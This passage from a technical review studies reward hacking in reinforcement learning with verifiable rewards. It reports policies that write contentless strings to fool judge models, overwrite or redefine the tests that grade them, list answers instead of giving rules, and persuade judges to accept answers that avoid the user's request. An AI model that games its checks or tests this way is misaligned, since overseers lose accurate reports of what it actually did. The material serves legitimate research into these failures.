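Phrases with a positive value led to plateaus, whether they were common or rare. "To the result" usually appears when the model is adding numbers in sequence, so rewarding the phrase at first also rewards good working. Once the phrase has spread to nearly every output, everything passes and the model stops improving. Common phrases with a negative value led to collapse. Rare phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared during training and did no harm, so a model trained with a checker that rewarded "let me verify" did about as well as one trained with an intact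 checker.

The one-prompt equation suggests why a rare trigger can die out even though the checker always rewards it, since a common accepted output gains probability faster than a rare one. At the start, about 16% of OLMo's answers were right and only 5.9% contained "let me verify". But "reason step by" also started out less common than right answers, at 12.8%, and it took over completely. The phrase comes from the instructions in the prompt, and OLMo learned to repeat those instructions over and over without giving an answer. Copying the same sentence works on every problem, so it probably spreads more easily than arithmetic does.

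This is also a weakness of conditional advantage as a predictor. The two phrases with negative values scored almost the same, −0.14 and −0.13, because the measure reflects how a phrase appears in the untrained model's answers. Before training, "reason step by" was only a mildly bad sign, and the endless repetition came later.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as a rule that the loss of accuracy follows conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. In the examples above, however, the final reward doesn't consistently rise or fall with this product. From the lowest product to the highest, the rewards are 0.02, 0.89, 0.72 and 0.68. It is safer to treat the two quantities separately, especially as the study covered only a threefold range of frequencies.

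The outcome also depends on the model's starting abilities. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python" during training, so that fault had no effect on it. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, however, the model collapsed at every threshold they tried except 0.01%, whereas the base models had levelled off. They suggest that accepting nearly correct answers encouraged little further improvement because the model could already produce them.

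### Why half the tolerance did more harm

Narrowing the tolerance made the outcome worse in an experiment by Egashira and colleagues. They halved the accepted interval, so that the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. The false-positive rate again rose to nearly 1, but the true reward ended lower than with the full interval, especially for OLMo. They attribute this to the one-sided signal, which pushes the model to overestimate or underestimate.

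Suppose the model estimates the earlier sum, 412 + 389 = 801, and its answers scatter around the value it aims for with a standard deviation of 32. A checker with a 10% tolerance on both sides passes everything from 721 to 881. Aiming at 801 gets about 99% of answers accepted, and no other aim does better.

If the checker passes only answers from 801 to 881, the right answer, 801, is at the very edge of what passes. Aiming at 801 puts half of the model's answers below the interval, while aiming at 841 gets 79% accepted. Training therefore pushes the model's aim 40 too high. If its estimates later become more precise, the model can keep aiming at 841 and pass every time, so there is no reward to pull it back towards 801.

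The one-sided checker accepts half as many wrong answers as the other checker and has a lower false-positive rate at the start. Someone who compared their error rates before training would therefore choose the one-sided checker, even though it is the worse of the two.

### Explanations with an exact score

In the arithmetic study, outputs were scored only as right or wrong, which is a crude measure, and every fault was a simple rule chosen by the experimenters. Arunkumar and colleagues used a graded true reward and modelled their faults on shortcuts that developers take in practice.

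The study's access gate applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are 124,416 possible combinations of features, few enough for a program to check them all. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the gate's decision regardless of the other features. A minimal reason is a sufficient set that is no longer sufficient if any feature is removed.

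The true reward combines two quantities. Precision P is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal reason. Recall R is the largest share of any single minimal reason that the explanation covers. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

with deductions for excessive length or the wrong decision word. One explanation in the training logs cited eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 0.375 and its recall 1, so its true reward was 0.55.

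The main experiments used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. After supervised training, it scored 0.731 on 96 explanations for gates it hadn't seen. Reinforcement learning then ran for 150 steps, each with one prompt and eight outputs. A step was therefore starved whenever its only group was uniform, and the trainer skipped it without changing the model.

The table lists the exact verifier and the seven degraded ones. Where there are two figures, they come from two seeds.

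| Verifier | Fault | Final true reward | Starved steps out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one of the gate's rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Judging model | A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Noise | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
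| Outcome-only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 | 137 |
| Recall-only | Ignores irrelevant extra features | 0.692 | 75 |
| Sufficiency | Rewards any set that settles the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The verifier reward would have been no help in choosing among these runs. It ended at 1.000 in four of them (the judging model, the outcome-only check, the recall-only check and one of the two sufficiency runs), while their true reward ranged from 0.667 to 0.865.

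Some inaccurate verifiers did no harm. By the end of training, the verifier with outdated rules scored explanations 0.3 to 0.4 too low, but models trained with it did as well as those trained on the exact reward. It still ranked explanations in nearly the right order, and training only compares outputs within the same group.

### Padding under the sufficiency check

The sufficiency check rewards an explanation for how fully the cited features determine the decision. Adding a feature can never make a set less sufficient, so a model can get the maximum score by citing nearly everything. The model learned to do this in both runs, with the average number of cited features rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other.

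The explanations got slightly shorter even as they cited more features, so a developer who watched only their length would have noticed nothing wrong. The example above, which cites eight features and has a true reward of 0.55, came from the last step of one of these runs. The verifier gave it a perfect score.

True reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667 in one model and 0.639 in the other. The drops are about 2.4 and 3.3 standard errors, so they are probably real. Both models finished more than 0.2 below the average of 0.871 with the exact reward. The recall-only check, which also lets irrelevant features through, produced the same habit, and the model's citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4.

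Between a third and a half of the steps in these runs were starved. On the other steps, the model did learn from the sufficiency check, but much of what it learned was to pad its outputs. Padding then made full scores more common, so fewer groups had any difference in scores to learn from.

Steady updates did not guarantee progress either. Training with the noisy verifiers had no starved steps, because the verifiers' random mistakes nearly always made some outputs score differently from others. At a misreading rate of 15%, about 80% of explanations have at least one of their ten features misread. The models trained at that rate finished at 0.678 and 0.648, no better than the model with 137 starved steps. At a rate of 5%, the result was 0.821.

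The study scores true reward exactly, but its definition of true reward has a weakness. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the padding model on public access rules that it hadn't trained on, and it scored 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. The differences were within the margin of error. The model still padded its answers, citing nearly every relevant feature along with many irrelevant ones, but the F₁ formula penalised this only lightly on these rules.

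### Do starved runs drift?

In the outcome-only run, roughly 99% of outputs passed, and 137 of the 150 steps were starved, leaving only 13 updates. The small loss of true reward was within the margin of error, so most of the harm was missed improvement.

Arunkumar and colleagues then rewrote the trainer in different software and ran eight more configurations, including some with a second model, Phi-3.5-mini. Padding under the sufficiency check lowered true reward relative to the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses were smaller than in the original experiments, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. They tested the size of the trained component, the numerical precision and the amount of training, and none of these explained the difference.

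Padding reportedly does more harm when the model starts out more capable. The loss from padding was 0.017 with a weak Phi model and 0.087 after longer supervised training. The difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so confirming this would take more runs.

The outcome-only check saturated again in the new software. In the first configuration, it starved 79 steps and the model ended 0.033 below its control. In a second, it starved 113 steps and the model ended 0.019 below its control. When they repeated the second configuration with another seed, the gap was 0.094, about as large as the loss from padding, although the verifier reward still looked perfect. They take this as a warning that a starved run can drift without any sign in its reward.

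The warning is reasonable, but the figure is weak evidence for it. The 0.094 is the gap from a control that finished at 0.812, so some or all of it may again be missed improvement. The two seeds also differ by slightly less than two standard errors.

In this trainer, a starved step leaves the model unchanged, so any drift must come from the few remaining steps. On those steps, the verifier compares outputs by their decision word or length, but the update also shifts any reasons that happened to accompany the right word. This agrees with the equation from Moya and colleagues, in which the mix of right answers and accepted errors keeps changing, more and more slowly, as long as some outputs fail.

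The arithmetic study contains a better example of change after saturation. With a tolerance of around 10% and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the true reward stayed level until about step 200 and then fell slightly. Egashira and colleagues noticed that the model had started writing more answers that were close but wrong. The other two algorithms didn't show this decline, but it means that a plateau isn't necessarily stable.

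True reward can also fall for reasons other than a faulty verifier. In one run by Arunkumar and colleagues, it fell to 0.401 even though the policy was training on the exact reward. That run used an earlier version of their trainer, which didn't limit the size of its updates. An experiment with a faulty verifier therefore needs a control run with an exact one, and with only one or two seeds per verifier, even the control result is uncertain.

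### When the task is too easy

The outcome-only run at the access gate had an easy check. The model could already produce the decision word before reinforcement learning began, so it didn't have to discover a trick. Most early answers from the arithmetic models graded with a tolerance failed, so those models had to change. Both kinds of run ended with little or no signal, but only the arithmetic runs show a policy reaching that state through learning.

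Arunkumar and colleagues also found starvation when nothing was wrong with the verifier. They converted 14 sets of public access rules into gates with exact scorers and trained on nine of them. In these rules a minimal reason usually has only one or two features, and the untrained model already scored 0.759 on the five held-out sets. With the exact reward, 85 of 150 training steps were starved, and training brought no clear gain.

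On the same rules, the outcome-only check starved 149 steps of a learning signal, so the model got only one update. Its true reward finished at 0.759, where it had started. That was 0.026 lower than with the exact reward, which is well within the error. The gap was small because the model had little left to learn, and the same starvation would produce a much larger gap on a task where it had more to learn.

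## Does it happen with the judges, rubrics and tests in use?

Even when nobody has planted a fault in the verifier, policies still settle on errors it accepts. The worst cases occurred with language models as judges, where true reward sometimes fell to almost nothing. With other verifiers true reward plateaued, and one leaky test suite did no measurable harm.

True reward is harder to measure here than in the arithmetic and access-gate experiments, because few of these tasks have an exact scorer. Researchers mostly use a stronger judge or a fuller test suite instead, and both can also be wrong.

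### Judges that pass an empty answer

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) grew out of a failed training run. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 30,000 questions, using a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge its responses. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94.26% of the trained policy's outputs on about 5,000 other questions were a single stock phrase. The phrase doesn't answer any question, so true reward was at most about 6%.

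Using a large judge gave little protection. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-72B passed strings with no content 66.8% of the time on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. If a judge passes a string on two thirds of questions, a policy that can answer fewer than two thirds of them correctly gets more reward by writing the string.

Training a policy out of this state is hard. By the covariance formula, an output that the policy writes every time gives no gradient, whatever its reward. Replacing the judge with a faultless one at this point would change nearly all the rewards, but the training signal would have to come from the few outputs that still differ.

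*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) shows that whether a run collapses can depend heavily on chance. It covers ten training runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, and within each set the runs differ only in their random seeds. Gupta and Joshi report that five of the ten MATH runs collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs. Across all 20 runs, the judge passed 13,190 wrong outputs out of 160,000, and 11,594 of these were empty.

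One MATH run produced coherent solutions up to step 149 and empty outputs by step 170. Only 216 of the run's 8,000 outputs were accepted errors, so a run can collapse even when that total is low. Since half of the MATH runs didn't collapse, one clean run is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Judges that score individual reasoning steps can fail too. Gupta and Joshi report that Agrawal and colleagues used such a judge as the reward for whole answers. The score rose at first while quality fell, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 71.1% to 31.2%.

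### Fine-tuned verifiers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* that fine-tuning a judge on examples of good judging, an obvious way to reduce its mistakes, can make it both more accurate and easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with a two-stage verifier. A rule-based checker, which almost never passes a wrong answer, examined each answer first. A small language model then rechecked the answers that the checker rejected.

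The policy averaged 58.3% on six benchmarks when an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters gave the second opinion, compared with 55.1% when the rule-based checker was used alone. Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the small model. Among answers that the rules had rejected, 73% of those it passed were correct, up from 68% before fine-tuning, and it passed 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%.

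The fine-tuned verifier worked well for about 450 iterations, and the policy's best checkpoint averaged 58.1%. Then the verifier reward jumped, but scores from GPT-4o, which Huang and colleagues used to estimate true reward, did not. Benchmark accuracy dropped and the run eventually collapsed, because the policy had learned to write meaningless text instead of solutions. In the run with the original small model, the verifier reward and GPT-4o scores did not diverge in this way.

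The accuracy test missed this weakness because its answers were models' genuine attempts at the problems. Huang and colleagues later tested the verifiers on text meant to fool them. Fine-tuning raised one type of attack's success rate from 21.7% to 35.0% but lowered another's from 20.8% to 10.6%.

### How often the policy stumbles on a flaw

As with planted faults, a judge's flaw matters only if the policy sometimes writes the text that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

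$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where N is the number of outputs per training step, p̂ is the share of the starting policy's outputs that consist of a given string, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that string. Exposure is therefore the number of rewards the string earns per step at the start. With 256 outputs per step, a string that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.

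Lyu and colleagues tested seven existing judges with natural flaws, but they first fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to write certain contentless strings occasionally. On hard problems, the policy came to exploit the judge in 12 of 21 runs. In all 12, the first string to take over was the one with the highest exposure. The string that the judge accepted most often took over first in only six.

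These runs also help explain Huang and colleagues' result. The policy exploited their fine-tuned verifier in all three runs on hard problems, but the original model in only one of three. The policy never exploited another judge, which accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems.

The policy didn't exploit any judge on easy problems, which it could already solve about three quarters of the time. If a contentless string is the only output in a group of eight that passes, its advantage is +2.65. If it is one of six that pass, its advantage is only +0.58. A policy therefore learns a trick fastest on problems it can rarely solve.

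In several runs, a second string later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once the first string fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that string's acceptance rate, so only a string with a higher rate can still become more likely. Rejections therefore keep pushing the policy towards strings that pass more reliably, until it finds one that always passes.

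Without the preparatory fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the base model resembled any of the strings, so the strings' exposure is below 0.03 even for a judge that accepts all of them. No string with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. This suggests that natural exploitation is uncommon at this scale, but 300 steps would also have been too few to see the break near iteration 450 in Huang and colleagues' run.

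### A logic checker that accepts lists

Programs that check logic exactly can also accept wrong answers. In one set of puzzles, the model reads descriptions of trains and must find the rule that separates eastbound from westbound ones, for example that every eastbound train has a red car. Because a correct rule can take many forms, the checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks the resulting labels, rather than comparing the rule with a reference. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name, without giving a general rule, also passes.

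In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with this checker for about 500 steps. To measure true reward, they renamed the trains and checked each answer again, since a genuine rule still works after renaming and a list doesn't. True reward and verifier reward rose together until about step 250. True reward then levelled off while verifier reward kept climbing, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. A second run, rewarded with the stricter check, had almost no gap.

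The first run plateaued, but the verifier was still scoring some answers higher than others. Its reward was rising at step 500, presumably because more and more answers were lists.

Unlike a rule, a list of trains always passes, much as code always passed under the "python" fault in the arithmetic study. That fault caused a collapse, but true reward only levelled off here, probably because models list trains mainly when they can't find the rule. If a list replaces an answer that would have been wrong anyway, true reward doesn't fall. When Helff and colleagues gave the puzzles to existing models, GPT-5 nano used lists on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and none of the 250 easiest.

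GPT-5 mini used more lists when it had more computing time to reason. Out of 1,000 puzzles, it used none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Helff and colleagues found no lists from models they believe had no RLVR training, and conclude that the behaviour comes from RLVR.

The comparison between existing models is weaker evidence than the training run, because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. Two Olmo 3 models also used no lists, even though they were trained with RLVR. A related version with longer training used lists on 13 puzzles, so the amount of training may matter.

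### Rubrics and partial credit

With a rubric, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge model marks as met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They estimated true reward with a panel of three frontier models from different companies.

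Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Subject | Wrong passes among all verdicts before training | Wrong share of new credit during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
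| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the panel's scores improved much less than the training reward and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, this policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. The weak medical judge's wrong credit grew the same way for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so using a larger policy didn't avoid the problem.

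The rise from 39% to 65% could have happened even if the policy exploited the judge no more than before. Suppose that 100 new credits include 39 wrong ones and 61 right ones. If the policy then makes fewer real improvements and the right ones fall to 21, the wrong share reaches 65% with the number of wrong credits unchanged. But Mahmoud and colleagues describe training as producing more errors of the same kinds, so more errors and fewer real improvements may both have contributed. In either case, the reward was increasingly for things the policy hadn't done.

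In 36% of the wrong credits, the response met only part of a criterion that had several parts. In about 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% the response came close to the required point without making it. The policy had not found a single phrase that would win credit by itself. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many. These errors are harder to spot than an empty output because each response looks like an honest, incomplete answer.

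The weak judge's reward was highest at or near the last checkpoint in both subjects, so training still had a signal, but much of that signal rewarded errors.

A better judge can't correct a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi report that on 78.4% of prompts, judges who compared responses without the rubric preferred the untrained model to the one trained with the strong judge. Many of the criteria required only that a response include something. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, responses became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Such a response can be an accepted error even if the judge applies every criterion correctly.

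### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether judges are harder to exploit if they reason before giving a score. They treated the scores from a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the true reward. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, with or without written reasoning, and then trained policies against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps.

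With the judges that scored directly, the training reward rose while the large model's scores eventually fell. With the reasoning judges, both rose, which looked like success.

But the outputs showed that a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned a formula for avoiding the user's request and persuading the judge that this was proper. The formula also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge for the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. In the benchmark's creative-writing section, the policy won about 90% of comparisons with the baseline model and ranked above much stronger systems such as o4-mini. The policy had therefore fooled the training judge, an outside benchmark and the intended measure of true reward.

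After fine-tuning, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with the large model on a fixed set of responses, so that test was a poor predictor of how differently they would behave in training.

The scoring method probably kept these runs from losing their training signal. Each judge could give a whole number from 0 to 9, but Liu and colleagues used the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. Two outputs rarely get exactly the same average, so the policy still gets a signal when both averages would round to the same whole number.

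### Majority votes

Some training methods use no reference answer and instead reward outputs that agree with the majority of their group. This verifier saturates by design, because when every output in a group gives the same answer, they all pass, whether or not the answer is right.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which, at the start, only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards were more accurate because, when the majority is wrong, most of the other answers are wrong too, and the verifier correctly rejects them. The study's method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2.

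Relying on agreement becomes riskier as training continues. In a longer run on a larger dataset, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 in about 260 steps, while the verifier reward kept rising. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

### Tests the policy can rewrite

Some coding environments let the policy change the test that grades it. In one openly released environment built on LeetCode programming problems, the submitted code can redefine the function that runs the tests. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack the tests in only 0.09% of its outputs. In every run, it learned to redefine the function within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training it passed wrong code this way 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem but redefined the function anyway.

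At 256 outputs per step, 0.09% is about one attempt every four steps, so the exposure was at most about 0.23. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no string that started with an exposure below 1.92 took over, but that minimum evidently doesn't apply to other training setups. It didn't hold in their follow-up runs either, where strings that started between 0.89 and 1.46 later replaced the first string to take over.

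*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler task, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model could overwrite its test file and edit the file that stated the problem. Two models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. In about 60% of its outputs, one of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changed the target to a number it could reach. The other six models had the same opportunity to cheat but improved at the task itself.

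Khalifa and colleagues accidentally included cheating in the worked examples they gave to other models. The examples came from o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem. They kept only solutions that passed the test, a common practice, but this filter can't remove successful cheating. After learning from these examples and then training on the task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct overwrote the test in about 96% of its outputs.

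Reward hacking can almost entirely replace problem solving. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Wu and Tang in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator. Its early attempts to do so failed and stopped for a time, but its hacking rate later reached 99.9%, and it solved only 1.2% of the problems. The early decline in cheating did not mean the problem was over.

Researchers left the loopholes in these environments on purpose, so the results show how readily a policy uses a loophole but don't show how many real environments have one. But Khalifa and colleagues note that others have documented the same kind of tampering in production training environments.

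### Where accepted errors did not spread

The best evidence on ordinary test suites comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang fixed the main hypotheses and analysis in advance, then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used an extended suite with about 105 per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

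In these runs, the original tests raised training reward by 8.37 points but left the models only 0.20 points behind on new tasks, with both sets of models scored by the extended suite. The gap was unlikely to exceed 0.75 points. Incorrect programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise.

Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and found that about 48% were definitely wrong. Most of the others failed because of other problems, such as extended tests that rejected acceptable code. Still, more than 1,300 faulty programs received reward under the original tests, and this did not make such programs more common.

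The untrained models already made most of these errors. Zhang examined 11 persistent types of accepted error, and for nine of them the characteristic wrong output made up at least as large a share of accepted errors before training as after. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the policy had not settled on a single one. Zhang concludes that the tests selected existing mistakes and didn't create new ones.

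The policy got plenty of reward signal in these runs too. On tasks where every accepted sample in an initial audit was wrong, about 77% of the reward groups still contained both passes and failures. But only 15% of those mixed groups contained a correct program, so in most of them the policy had no correct program to favour.

The small gap is only partly reassuring, because a small model learns little in a short run, which limits how much harm a bad verifier can do. Models trained on either suite gained only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second benchmark. A loss of 0.75 points would be roughly a third of the average gain.

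Zhang repeated the comparison with two other small models and again found no growth in accepted errors. In DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the share of these errors fell. This partly resolves the earlier puzzle, because the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen suggested that errors which pass on only a few prompts should become rarer, and they did in one of the three models.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes another case in which hacking hardly spread, even though the researchers were trying to produce it. Their roughly 750 coding problems contained 26 kinds of deliberate loophole, with hints in the problem descriptions. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the loopholes very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that weak tests had missed.

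EleutherAI suggests that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalise hacking from one problem to another. After fine-tuning on examples of 13 kinds of loophole, Qwen 3 32B used other kinds unprompted less than 5% of the time, compared with about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. Both models found about 35% when prompted to, so they differed mainly in their tendency to use loopholes rather than their ability to find them.

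Yet Qwen3-4B, from the same family, learned to cheat on LeetCode problems within 100 steps. One difference is that a single trick worked on every LeetCode problem, while EleutherAI divided 26 loopholes among its problems. If it divided them evenly, each worked on only about 4% of the problems. This fits the hypothesis that an error spreads more easily when it passes on many prompts, although the two environments also differed in their prompts and training settings.

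The largest gap in this evidence is about coding agents. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. They found no study that trains a policy on such tasks and measures how the faulty tests affect it. The policies in the training studies they surveyed rarely have more than 32 billion parameters.

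## How does this differ from over-optimising a reward model?

When GPT-4o-mini judged a policy's medical answers against a rubric, the reward it gave was highest at or near the last checkpoint, but the policy's score on a separate medical benchmark had peaked 250 steps earlier. The run had enough training signal throughout. Its problem was over-optimisation, in which the verifier reward keeps rising while the true reward peaks and then falls. The standard measurements of this pattern come from learned reward models.

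### A reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the best-known study of reward model over-optimisation, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because tracking true quality throughout training would have taken a huge number of human judgements. They defined this model's score, the gold reward, as the true reward. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons, and trained policies against the smaller models.

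As a measure of how far training has gone, they use the distance

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

between the trained policy and the initial one. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d is roughly proportional to training time. The gold reward, counted from its starting value, followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

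The coefficient α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose this form because it fitted well, but they note that it can't hold very near the start, where its slope is infinite. While the true reward rose and then fell, the smaller model's score kept rising, eventually about in proportion to d.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α barely changed. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they hardly beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at nearly the same distance, so the larger policy did not over-optimise sooner.

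The pattern doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a fixed model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The true reward still followed d(α − βd), with different coefficients. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it later predicted the results up to 60,000.

### Where the peak lies

To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the derivative of R to zero:

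$$\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

At this distance the true reward has risen by βd*. With invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, the true reward peaks at d ≈ 10.3, where the KL divergence is about 106 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) and the gain is about 3.1. The gain falls back to zero at d ≈ 28, which is e times the peak distance.

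If training stops at c times the peak distance, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is c(1 − log c), whatever the coefficients. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps 85% of the gain, and stopping at twice the peak distance keeps 61%. The peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 nearly doubles the peak distance, to 20.1, and raises the peak gain to 5.0.

### What later work confirmed and changed

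Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold reward. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. Response length is often suspected as a cause of the decline, but correcting for it didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

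Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one by treating the problem as choosing from a list of responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

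where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The K term agrees with the early rise that Gao and colleagues saw, since √K is the distance d. The other term is a ceiling set by the data. If pM is 10,000, the ceiling is 4.45σ, and a budget beyond 9.9 nats can't raise it. Ten times as much data raises the ceiling by only 11%, to 4.94σ, and the useful budget to 12.2 nats.

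Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The prediction explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in M. However, the bound levels off once K passes the useful budget, so it limits the gain but doesn't explain why the true reward falls. Their experiments also used best-of-n and a direct reweighting of outputs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain, so a budget in nats from those methods doesn't apply to it.

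### The direction and the size of the gradient

Under plain gradient ascent, the parameters move along the gradient of the verifier reward. By the chain rule, the two rewards then change at the rates

$$\frac{dJ_{\mathrm{proxy}}}{dt} = \lVert \nabla J_{\mathrm{proxy}} \rVert^2, \qquad \frac{dJ_{\mathrm{true}}}{dt} = \nabla J_{\mathrm{true}} \cdot \nabla J_{\mathrm{proxy}}$$

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score rises throughout. The true reward rises while its gradient broadly agrees with the reward model's, peaks when the two gradients are perpendicular, and then falls. In saturation, the gradient of the verifier reward is close to zero, so both the verifier reward and the true reward barely change. There may well be a direction that would improve the true reward, but training on the verifier reward doesn't push the policy that way.

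Razin and colleagues draw the same distinction for reward models. Accuracy determines whether the gradient leads towards better outputs, and reward variance determines how large the gradient is. Over-optimisation results from inaccurate rewards, and saturation results from too little variance in them.

The access-gate experiments roughly measure the two together. Arunkumar and colleagues define a verifier's selection error as the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. Across 13 runs, the loss of true reward relative to exact training was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the fraction of steps that produced an update. Verifiers that scored too generously did more harm per unit than those that scored too harshly. The outcome-only check had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as guessing, but it produced only 13 updates, so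 the formula predicts modest harm. The actual loss was about twice the prediction, presumably because a model that stops improving also falls behind a control that continues to improve. The size of the effect didn't carry over to their second set of software, so the formula can at best rank verifiers by how much harm they do.

The table compares the two failures.

| | Over-optimisation | Saturation on accepted errors |
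|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward | Keeps rising | Flat at its maximum |
| True reward | Rises, peaks and falls | Levels off too low, or falls before and during saturation |
| Size of the gradient | Substantial | Close to zero |
| Direction of the gradient | Away from true quality after the peak | Away from the few rejected outputs |
| More training | Further decline | Little change, or slow drift |
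| Stopping early | Recovers the peak | Recovers nothing after a plateau; may help after a collapse |
| KL penalty | Ends the run at a shorter distance, like stopping early | Holds the policy to the reference policy's mix of right and wrong outputs |

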